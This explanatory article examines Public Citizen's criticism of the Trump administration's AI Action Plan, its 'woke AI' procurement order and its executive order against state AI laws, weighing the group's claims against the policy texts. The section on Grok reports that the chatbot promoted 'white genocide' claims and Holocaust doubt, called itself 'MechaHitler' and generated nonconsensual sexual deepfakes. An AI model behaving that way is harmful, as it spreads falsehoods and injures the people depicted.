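# Public Citizen's criticism of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and AI executive orders

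## Who is Public Citizen, and what did the Trump administration decide about AI?

Public Citizen is an American consumer advocacy group that has opposed the second Trump administration's artificial intelligence (AI) policy since January 2025. It mainly criticises the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order issued the same day against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, and a December 2025 executive order aimed at state AI laws. The group argues that these policies serve the technology industry and that the industry helped to write them. The administration describes them as a programme for national leadership. Kratsios (2025), the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told a Senate subcommittee that the plan was "a giant leap" beyond the steps Trump took towards American dominance in AI during his first term.

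### The group and its people

Ralph Nader, the lawyer and consumer activist, founded Public Citizen in 1971. He left its board in 1980, and the group has long stressed that it acts independently of him. It lobbies Congress, sues federal agencies, petitions regulators and publishes research. Public Citizen's *About Us* page states that the group takes no government or corporate money and, with rare exceptions, endorses no candidates. But the group is not neutral towards President Trump. Its *Experts* page lists two research directors for a "Trump Accountability Project", and in 2025 it helped organise the "No Kings" protests against his administration.

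Public Citizen has given different figures for its membership. On 10 September 2025, it told senators in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025) that it had more than 500,000 members and supporters. On 27 October, its *Comment on OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025) put the number at more than a million, and the group has used that figure since. Neither filing explains who counts as a supporter, so the million is a rough measure of reach and may include many people who pay no dues.

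Most of the group's statements on AI come from six people. Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert are its co-presidents. J.B. Branch, its "Big Tech Accountability Advocate" through 2025, signed both of those filings and testified before the House; the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard now lists Branch as the group's Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy. Rick Claypool is a research director who writes on corporate wrongdoing and the technology industry's political spending. Ilana Beller organises for the group's democracy campaign and is the contact for its lists of state deepfake bills. Tyson Slocum runs the energy programme, which covers data centres' electricity use. The group had already published reports on chatbots in 2023 and on military AI in 2024.

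### A stake in state law

Public Citizen also had its own work to defend, because it writes model bills that state legislators can introduce. Its *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* covers realistic but false images, audio or video of a candidate or party that are intended to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Other drafts cover sexual deepfakes of real people and chatbots that users might mistake for human professionals.

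On the day the AI Action Plan came out, Beller, Branch and colleagues described the results of this work in *Trump Administration’s Reckless AI Agenda*. They reported that the group had worked directly with legislators in over 40 states on election deepfakes, and that 28 states had passed laws. They also reported that 45 states had some form of regulation on intimate deepfakes.

The figure of 28 matches Public Citizen's *Tracker* of election bills only if Massachusetts is included, and its law had expired that February. Only five states had such laws before 2024, as Public Citizen noted while the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont added laws in 2026 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which left 31 states with a law by November 2026. Public Citizen's October 2025 *Tracker* of intimate deepfake bills shows enacted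 laws in 46 states, but those in Mississippi and West Virginia protect only minors.

It is harder to say how much credit the group deserves. Beller and colleagues describe the 45 states as a result of its work with legislators. But Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 new state laws on deepfakes between January and 10 July 2025, 42 of them on sexually explicit material, and many people and groups contributed to that many laws. There is some direct evidence that Public Citizen's drafts reached lawmakers. The Alaska legislature's files include a set of slides, *Non-Consensual Intimate Deepfakes*, with a link to the group's model bill. In October 2025, however, Alaska was one of the four states that still had no intimate-deepfake law.

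Public Citizen had spent years working on state laws that federal action might override, and it kept drafting them after the AI Action Plan appeared. It published model state laws on AI in health coverage decisions in August 2025 and on children's chatbots in October. This work gives the group a nonfinancial stake in the outcome, which helps explain why so much of its criticism concerns the fate of state law.

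### The federal decisions, January 2025 to March 2026

- **20 January 2025.** Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order of October 2023 on the risks of AI. He did so on his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled a long list of Biden's decisions, according to the law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).
- **23 January 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called on agencies to undo measures they had taken under Biden's order. It also gave senior officials until July to write an AI action plan.
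- **23 July 2025.** The White House published the AI Action Plan, 28 pages of recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and global influence. Trump signed three orders the same day: one on permits for data centres, one on exports of American AI, and the "woke AI" order on which language models agencies may buy.
- **11 December 2025.** Trump signed the state-law order, which Baker McKenzie, a law firm, lists under its official title, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws, five months after the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium.
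- **March 2026.** The White House published a legislative framework, its outline of the AI statute it wanted from Congress.

### What a plan, an order and a statute can do

The AI Action Plan has no legal force of its own. It recommends steps to federal agencies, and nothing changes until an agency takes one. For example, it recommended that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and OSTP did so on 26 September in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. A month later Public Citizen replied that the government should not suspend or weaken any existing consumer, labour, environmental or civil-rights law for the sake of AI. The exchange itself changed no rules. OSTP also wrote in its notice that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation" and needed policy frameworks, some of them regulatory. Public Citizen's reply attacks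 a "deregulatory AI agenda" but does not mention that concession.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it must rest on powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Agencies have to obey it, and it affects companies and states mostly through what the agencies then do. Biden's AI order reached further than most because it relied on an existing statute. Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* explains that the order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of high-risk systems share their safety-test results with the government before release. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and Trump ended Biden's with a signature.

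A statute, or act of Congress, can bind companies and states directly, and it lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Public Citizen prefers statutes to executive orders. In its September filing, the group argued that Congress, and not the executive alone, must set the rules, or the country would suffer "policy whiplash, litigation, and uncertainty". This is a good argument, and it applies equally to Biden's order, which the group had defended in January.

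Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, Congress can set a floor, which every state must meet and any state may exceed, or a ceiling, which no state may exceed. It can also remove state rules and put little in their place. Public Citizen does not object to federal AI law, but wants it to set a floor. In *From Principles to Policy*, testimony to a House committee the day before Trump signed the state-law order, Branch (2025) asked for a strong federal minimum that left states free to respond to new harms, and accused Republicans in Congress of offering "a vacuum" instead.

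The group's other charge is industry capture, in which an industry uses money, personnel or access to steer the policy that ought to govern it. Because a government may favour light rules for its own reasons, a policy that companies like is not enough to prove capture. A critic needs evidence that the donations, appointments or meetings affected what the government decided. Public Citizen usually blames "Big Tech", its label for large technology companies and their main investors, though its reports differ on exactly who that includes.

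### "A giant handout": the first response

In Public Citizen's January 2025 press statement *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Weissman blamed the revocation on "tech libertarian extremists" around the president. Weissman said they wanted higher profits, not faster innovation, and called the result "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends". Weissman also argued that Biden's order would have made AI better as well as safer, because smart regulation encourages innovation.

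The administration had not yet issued its AI Action Plan or an order on state laws. It had only relieved AI developers of the duty to report their safety tests under Biden's order, and had given out no public money. Weissman's four sentences assert a motive but give no evidence for it. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, treated the revocation as a campaign promise kept. A promise to voters can also please donors, so capture remains possible, but the revocation by itself is weak evidence of it.

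The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) shared Weissman's reading. On 31 January, EPIC (2025) condemned what it called an "all-gas, no-brakes approach to AI" backed by technology leaders close to the president.

### The People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July 2025, the day before the administration published its AI Action Plan, Public Citizen joined more than 90 organisations in launching the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, was one of the conveners. The coalition extends well beyond technology policy groups to include unions (the Service Employees International Union, the teachers' union AFT and the Writers Guild of America East), environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth, civil-rights bodies such as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and opponents of monopoly such as the Open Markets Institute.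 More organisations joined later, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, puts the total above 130.

Despite its title, the document is closer to a statement of principles than a plan. The signatories asked for AI policy that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". They wanted good jobs, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. They also wanted teachers, workers, patients' carers and the communities most affected to decide where AI is used, and to be able to reject some systems entirely. That last demand is the strongest, since it would give people outside the industry and the government something like a veto, but the coalition did not say how this would work. It left the "concrete pathways" to its members, who differ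 in what they want. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*, for instance, called on regulators to block mergers and break up concentrations of power in the AI business.

The coalition was firmer about who was to blame. In Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight to Trump's Industry-Backed AI*, the heads of AI Now said the White House plan "is written by Big Tech interests", and Branch called the administration's latest directive "a billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech". They spoke before the plan was published, but details had already leaked. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, collected reports from the preceding days that described looser environmental rules for data centres and the subjects of the three orders.

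The coalition argued that industry wrote the plan, citing lobbying, the drafting officials' Silicon Valley connections, and a "wishlist" of recommendations that companies had sent them. The wishlist is the weakest evidence because it shows only what companies wanted. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that the government had invited comments from anyone and received over 10,000. Critics also commented. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that the think tank's technology programmes had filed comments on the official plan before its Open Technology Institute signed the rival one. The drafters' connections are a more serious matter, as is the question of whose recommendations ended up in the text.

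A day later, Beller and colleagues at Public Citizen asked Congress for product liability and safety requirements for AI systems, independent audits, labels on all AI-generated content, a ban on surveillance-based advertising, and human control over autonomous weapons. They also wanted energy regulators to oversee data centres to keep electricity rates fair for other customers. In general, they wanted AI companies to have to prove a product safe before releasing it to the public, as they said makers of cars, food and medicine must. The comparison fits medicine best, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and most foods need no federal approval before sale. A rule that made every AI developer prove safety in advance would therefore be stricter than the one for cars.

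## What did Public Citizen object to in the AI Action Plan and the "woke AI" order?

Public Citizen set out its objections to the AI Action Plan in a press release on the day of publication, an article a week later and its September statement to the Senate. The release, *Trump’s AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, is the least reliable of the three. It says the plan "revokes the Biden-era AI Executive Order", which Trump had already revoked in January. It also says the plan weakens oversight of AI in federal procurement, although the "woke AI" order of the same day added conditions to federal purchases. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) were more careful in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* and gave page numbers for most of their objections.

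Their title is fair on deregulation. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, also calls the plan clearly deregulatory. The plan puts the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, in charge of a government-wide search for regulations to revise or repeal. The effects of the individual recommendations are harder to judge.

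### States, regulators and standards

In the release, Branch said that states were "held hostage" and must either stop protecting residents from dangerous AI or lose federal money. The plan's wording is narrower. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reproduces a passage in which the White House wants to keep "AI-related Federal funding" from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". In the same sentence, the White House promises to leave states free to adopt "prudent laws" that do not restrict innovation too much.

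Public Citizen left that promise out of the release and the Senate statement. Branch and colleagues quoted it in their article and took it as an acknowledgement of state lawmakers' concerns, but objected that the plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "unduly restrictive". This is the better argument, because whoever decides which laws are prudent would control the money, and a state could not know in advance whether a bill would cost it a grant.

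The plan also asks the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. Branch and colleagues saw this as a possible but poor route to preempting those laws, because Republicans have long opposed giving the commission authority over the internet and Supreme Court decisions weigh against it.

The plan also calls for a review of investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, so that they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Branch and colleagues described this as an instruction to "stand down". That goes beyond the text, since a review could leave every case in place. But they mentioned only existing investigations, while Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, interprets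 the review as covering settled ones too. At least one supporter expected the review to have a real effect. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements, includes praise from the Consumer Choice Center for "quashing legal theories" that would slow consumers' access to AI.

The plan would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Branch and colleagues said the change put political preferences ahead of scientific evaluation. They have a point, because the plan would remove whole topics rather than correct errors about them. Still, companies can keep testing for racial bias even if the guide no longer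 mentions DEI.

Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out products under relaxed rules while an agency supervises. Branch and colleagues warned that without public disclosure, harm mitigation or civil liability, sandboxes "may function more as exemptions than safeguards". The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for participants to share their data and results openly, which meets part of the objection, but it leaves open who would pay if a test injured somebody. Landry Signé, a scholar in the Brookings collection, recommended sandboxes so that governments can adjust their rules as they learn.

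The group liked a few parts of the plan. Branch and colleagues welcomed its recognition that malicious deepfakes are a legal and social threat, but found it unconvincing days after Trump had shared a fake video of President Obama's arrest. They called its support for open-source AI "notable" but wanted a guarantee that civil-society groups would have a say. They were more doubtful about its worker training, which they compared with retraining schemes that had failed to bring stable jobs to post-industrial towns.

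### Data centres and public money

Gilbert said the data centre order would allow building "without requiring environmental review or local input" and called it "a fossil fuel subsidy in disguise". The plan does aim to shorten federal review. It proposes categorical exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which exempt a class of projects from the usual full study, along with a uniform Clean Water Act permit and the use of federal land. None of these proposals removes state or local permit requirements. Branch and colleagues predicted that Trump would override those requirements by declaring emergencies, probably only in states that Democrats run. Public Citizen was already challenging emergency orders for coal and gas plants, so the prediction had some basis, but the article gives no evidence that Trump would single out Democratic states.

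The charge about fossil fuels is partly right. Branch and colleagues noted that the order's definitions implicitly leave out wind and solar power, so a data centre with its own gas plant can get faster permits but one with a solar farm cannot. The definitions also cover nuclear and geothermal equipment, which Gilbert did not mention. Fossil-fuel producers expected to gain. The White House collection includes statements from Chevron, from the National Mining Association, which called the coal fleet "essential to U.S. AI leadership", and from an oil and gas workers' group that wrote "Demand = Drilling".

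The order authorises loan guarantees and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to take a project's output. Gilbert said the order would "seemingly hand billions in public funds" to energy and technology companies. Branch and colleagues identified two possible sources: $1 billion available under the Defense Production Act and $200 billion in funding authority at a Defense Department office. These could supply billions, but the order did not commit that money, and neither sum was reserved for data centres. A loan guarantee also costs taxpayers the face value only if the borrower defaults.

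In September, the group added that PJM, the country's largest electricity grid, had warned of bill increases above 20% in some areas with many data centres. The warning supports the group's demand that data centres pay the costs they cause, but it cannot reflect the plan's effects, because no data centre approved under the July plan would have been drawing power by September.

### Does regulation hold back innovation?

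The administration defended the plan as a matter of national competition. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told reporters that "to win the race, you need to have the biggest ecosystem", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in the administration's announcement, *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), that American dominance in AI was necessary for prosperity and security. On this view, a rule that slows American companies also helps China.

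Some independent readers found merit in the plan. Mark Muro of Brookings thought it could be "moderately helpful" in preparing American regions for AI if the government funded and carried it out well. He praised its support for research and workforce skills but faulted it for treating environmental rules as mere obstacles. Ivan Lopez, writing in the same collection as Muro, thought its proposals for evaluating AI models pointed in the right direction but warned that a "try-first" culture in hospitals would do more harm than good. Signé praised its reliance on the private sector but found too little in it about accountability.

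Public Citizen told the Senate that the argument against state regulation was "an industry talking point with no basis in reality". As evidence, it cited the valuations of OpenAI (over $500 billion), Palantir ($360 billion), Anthropic ($183 billion) and Perplexity ($20 billion). These figures show that the industry grew under the state laws then in force. But the laws the group listed are narrow, covering sexual and electoral deepfakes, cloned voices in Tennessee, and mental-health chatbots in Utah and Nevada. Public Citizen wants rules for how developers test general-purpose models before release, and none of these laws includes any.

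A list of the most valuable companies also leaves out any small firm that gave up because of compliance costs. The same statement calls AI products "unregulated", and if they are, their makers' success cannot show that regulation is harmless.

The administration's evidence was also thin, because it adopted the plan before asking businesses which federal rules were holding them back. In its October reply, Public Citizen (2025) named no rule it would drop. It listed six statutes to preserve and enforce, including the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the law on children's online privacy. It also asked for new federal standards, several of which it had already requested from Congress in July, such as independent audits and labels on AI-generated content. Its other proposals included limits on employers' surveillance of workers, a ban on sexualised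 or manipulative AI companions for minors, and studies of data centres' effect on the grid.

The group argued that such rules would speed adoption by building trust. It cited a Pew survey in which 62% of American adults lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 59% doubted the industry's efforts. The survey shows distrust, but it doesn't show that distrust keeps people from using AI.

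The filing proposed these standards as a minimum that state laws could exceed, which would protect people in states with no AI laws. It would not satisfy a company that objects to following different rules in different states, because a company selling a product nationally might still have to meet the strictest state's rules. Public Citizen replies that Congress has been slower to act than the states.

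### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The "woke AI" order covers only the large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

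Trump's order cites real failures as its reason, such as one company's model changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. A buyer may reasonably refuse such a product. Branch and colleagues objected that the order replaces one ideology with another. The order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it says distort outputs, and names no right-wing dogma. Sorelle Friedler made the related argument in the Brookings collection that companies have to decide what their models will and will not produce, and that the government should not make those decisions for them.

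The order's text supports the charge of one-sidedness, but not the article's claim that agencies must reject models that "incorporate DEI-related training data or outputs". The two principles do not mention training data. They restrict what a developer deliberately builds into the outputs, and a model may explain critical race theory when asked. A vendor can even keep an ideological judgment in its model if it discloses that judgment, for example in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The article's reading probably comes from the order's preamble, which criticizes the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory.

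Branch and colleagues also wrote that models which perpetuate white supremacist narratives "would appear to pass muster", but within a month Public Citizen was arguing that they would not.

### Three letters about Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On 28 August, Public Citizen (2025) and 31 other organisations asked OMB's director, Russell Vought, to bar Grok from all federal work, arguing that it violated the "woke AI" order. They cited the order as 14099, but its correct number is 14319.

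The coalition cited news reports that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, questioned the Holocaust death toll, repeated climate-denial arguments, made sexual images of people without their consent and called itself "MechaHitler". It also said that xAI had refused to publish safety tests. Much of this behaviour came from the public chatbot on X, Musk's social network, so it is only indirect evidence of how a version set up for agencies would behave.

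The evidence fits the truth-seeking principle better than the neutrality principle. Holocaust denial is false whatever the developer intended, but the neutrality principle forbids only judgments that a developer encodes on purpose. In their second letter, the groups quoted Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" as an admission of failure. But the remark would help xAI under the neutrality principle, which makes an exception for judgments that users prompt.

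In September, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency for $0.42 each until March 2027. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), dated 29 October, asked OMB to suspend the agreement and publish any safety tests. Its main new evidence was Senate testimony by Kratsios, who was shown examples of Grok's antisemitic output and said that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". When asked about a Grok post about the model's training being conservative, he answered that a model would violate the order "if" it was not truth-seeking or accurate.

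The coalition called this an official acknowledgement that Grok's outputs broke the order. Kratsios had conceded that the examples were bad, but had not ruled on whether the model complied. But FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* (2025) reported that, according to an agency official, GSA's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines. The coalition had a stronger case for asking GSA to publish that assessment, since outsiders could not otherwise tell what the team had tested.

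The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. The guidance repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It too gets the order's number wrong, in a footnote. Agencies must collect at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, such as bias test results. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages them to follow the principles.

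Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* described the guidance as closer to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than to a campaign against "woke" software. Hickok (2026) found it too weak in Lawfare, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Both weaknesses could help Grok. Agencies need to revise an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend it. But any new order for a language model must include the principles, which should cover an agency that bought Grok in 2026.

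The coalition did not use this opening. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), sent on 2 February, relies on two older OMB memos and does not cite the December one. It concentrates on Grok's production of sexualised images of women and children, and asks for an immediate suspension and an investigation. The groups wrote that on 28 December alone Grok had reportedly made about one nonconsensual sexual deepfake a minute. The Washington Post article they linked to credits that rate to Copyleaks, a detection company, which estimated it for "one point" in a week. The estimate is alarming, but the groups stretched it to cover a whole day.

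This last letter is stronger because it depends least on the "woke AI" order. An agency can reject a product that generates child abuse images without deciding what counts as ideology. In the August letter, the coalition had asked for a decision about ideology. It called the order and the AI Action Plan "a clear and unequivocal framework", four weeks after Branch and colleagues had said that the order's idea of neutrality was partisan and could chill free expression. Holding the administration to its own rule was fair, and it exposed how selectively the administration applied that rule. But if OMB could ban Grok for its slant, it could also ban another company's model for the opposite slant.

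In the August letter, Public Citizen also argues more broadly that "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted" by the federal government until Congress passes robust AI legislation. The group would therefore have opposed buying Grok even if OMB had found it neutral. Public Citizen could use the order to argue against Grok but could not sue to enforce it, because the order's final section gives outsiders no such right.

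### The principles and Grok in 2026

Technology companies also objected to the principles when GSA turned them into contract language in 2026. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft clause, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points. The version that GSA issued in the autumn drops most of that language. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Kratsios had told senators that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but GSA capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the affected order.

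Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, told Will for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that the changes showed how unworkable the order's requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to deal with its maker. Branch and colleagues had expressed a similar fear in July 2025, though the clause gives officials less discretion than the order did.

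On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which until then had offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that three million people could use the portal.

A month later the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites and runs on Gemini and Grok. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked the chatbot about the 2020 election, it replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. The site had begun to refuse "political questions" before Trump finished speaking at the launch.

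## Can a president override state AI laws by executive order?

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws instead directs federal agencies to sue states, threaten their funding and build a legal case against the laws. He issued it after Congress declined to pass a statute blocking them.

### The moratorium in Congress

In May 2025 the House was working on a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Branch opposed the moratorium in a statement to a House subcommittee, Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*. Its best argument is that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them. When some members suggested that a federal law would follow, Branch answered, "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan." The state laws at stake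 included North Dakota's requirement that doctors, not automated tools, make healthcare decisions, and Kentucky's safeguards against discrimination by state agencies that use AI.

Branch also listed deaths, wrongful arrests and frauds linked to AI as the harms that "await American consumers" if Congress preempted state law. These are reasons to regulate AI, but because they all happened while states were free to legislate, they don't show how much worse a moratorium would make things.

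Opposition to the moratorium went well beyond consumer groups. Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 40 states and territories wrote to congressional leaders against it, as Bedayn reported in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

Senators had rejected a long ban with no federal standard attached, and some were open to preemption on other terms, so Branch's later description of the vote as a rejection of "Big Tech's preemption scheme" reads too much into it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating the moratorium, and by March 2026 she had a draft AI bill of her own. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its briefing *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), called her draft the clearest example of how the White House's proposals could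 become a statute, and took it as a sign that Congress might preempt state laws selectively.

### "Mostly bluster"

When news outlets reported in November 2025 that an executive order was coming, Weissman called Trump "the industry's well-paid waterboy" in Public Citizen's *Expected Trump AI Executive Order Does the Bidding of Big Tech*. Branch accused lobbyists of "running to the White House" after losing in the Senate. The sequence of events fits Branch's complaint, but a president may pursue a policy that Congress has declined to enact if existing law gives him the power.

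Trump signed the order on 11 December. Public Citizen wrote in *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish* that the order "threatens to nullify dozens of laws across red and blue states". In the same piece, Weissman called the order "mostly bluster" because "the President cannot unilaterally preempt state law", and predicted that it would lose in court.

Public Citizen's description of the order as mostly bluster seems to conflict with its warning about the order nullifying dozens of state laws. Both could hold if states dropped laws to avoid the cost of a lawsuit or the loss of a grant, even if Trump had no power to void those laws. But Public Citizen's release mentioned neither the lawsuits nor the grants, so it did not explain this risk to readers.

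### Why preemption needs a statute

Weissman was right about the law, because an executive order is not an act of Congress. A federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has delegated to it. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) quoted the case in comments that 20 other attorneys general joined.

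Congress sometimes preempts state law expressly. Its cigarette-labelling statute, for instance, forbids states to add their own health requirements to the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. Courts can also find implied preemption, typically where a company could not obey both the state and the federal rule, or where the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law for the state law to conflict with, and Congress has passed no general statute on AI.

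Courts can also strike down a state law without any preemption, for example if it unlawfully restricts speech or puts too great a burden on trade between states. The Justice Department can therefore defeat a state AI law without a federal AI statute if it persuades a judge that the law is unconstitutional. Weissman's reassurance did not mention this possibility.

### The order, part by part

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can sue, but it cannot void a law itself, and a judge will not strike one down merely because it conflicts with Trump's policy. (The department announced a different task force in November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task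 force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

Section 4 required the Commerce Department to publish, by 11 March 2026, an evaluation that lists "onerous" state laws. The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Listing a law does not invalidate it, but the funding condition and one of the agency proceedings depend on the list. Commerce missed the deadline and had still not published the evaluation in spring 2026, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block.

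Section 5 ties federal funding to the list, in a firmer version of the AI Action Plan's clause on funding. States with "onerous" laws are to lose "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal broadband programme of about $42 billion, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These are the funds left over once states have paid for building networks. Federal law may not allow much withholding. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told a hearing in June 2026 that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants, which could include a binding agreement that a state will not enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

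A threat to withhold money can work before any court rules on it, because a governor who needs the money may not want to wait. However, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found no indication that the White House had withheld money under the order. Arielle Roth, the head of the agency that runs BEAD, said at the June hearing that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition.

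Meanwhile, about $20 billion in BEAD funding was delayed for every state, regardless of its AI laws. The agency released some of it in September for a new round of construction, as Neenan reported in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). At the end of that month, six senators from both parties were still asking how states could use the rest, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. California, which has passed several AI laws, accepted BEAD funding in November. It disputed the administration's conditions, but the contested state rules concerned net neutrality and telephone carriers' duty to serve everyone, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

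Section 6 calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The section's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes the list, so Commerce's delay also delays this step. The commission would also have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI models. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) noted that Trump had not specified one.

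Section 7 gave the FTC until March to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The FTC issued a proposed statement on 1 July 2026. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, the FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to aim for accuracy, so a company deceives them if it steers the outputs towards another goal without telling them, even to comply with state law. A state law that requires such steering may then conflict with the federal ban and be preempted.

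This argument is flawed because the FTC accepts that a prominent disclosure can change what consumers expect. A company could therefore adjust its model as the state requires, tell its users, and obey both laws. In their objections, the attorneys general pointed out that the FTC concedes its statute "does not expressly preempt state law". They also denied that a model has a neutral output for a state to distort, since developers already shape outputs through their choice of data and training methods. Even if the FTC adopted the statement, a court would still have to accept the FTC's theory before any state law was preempted.

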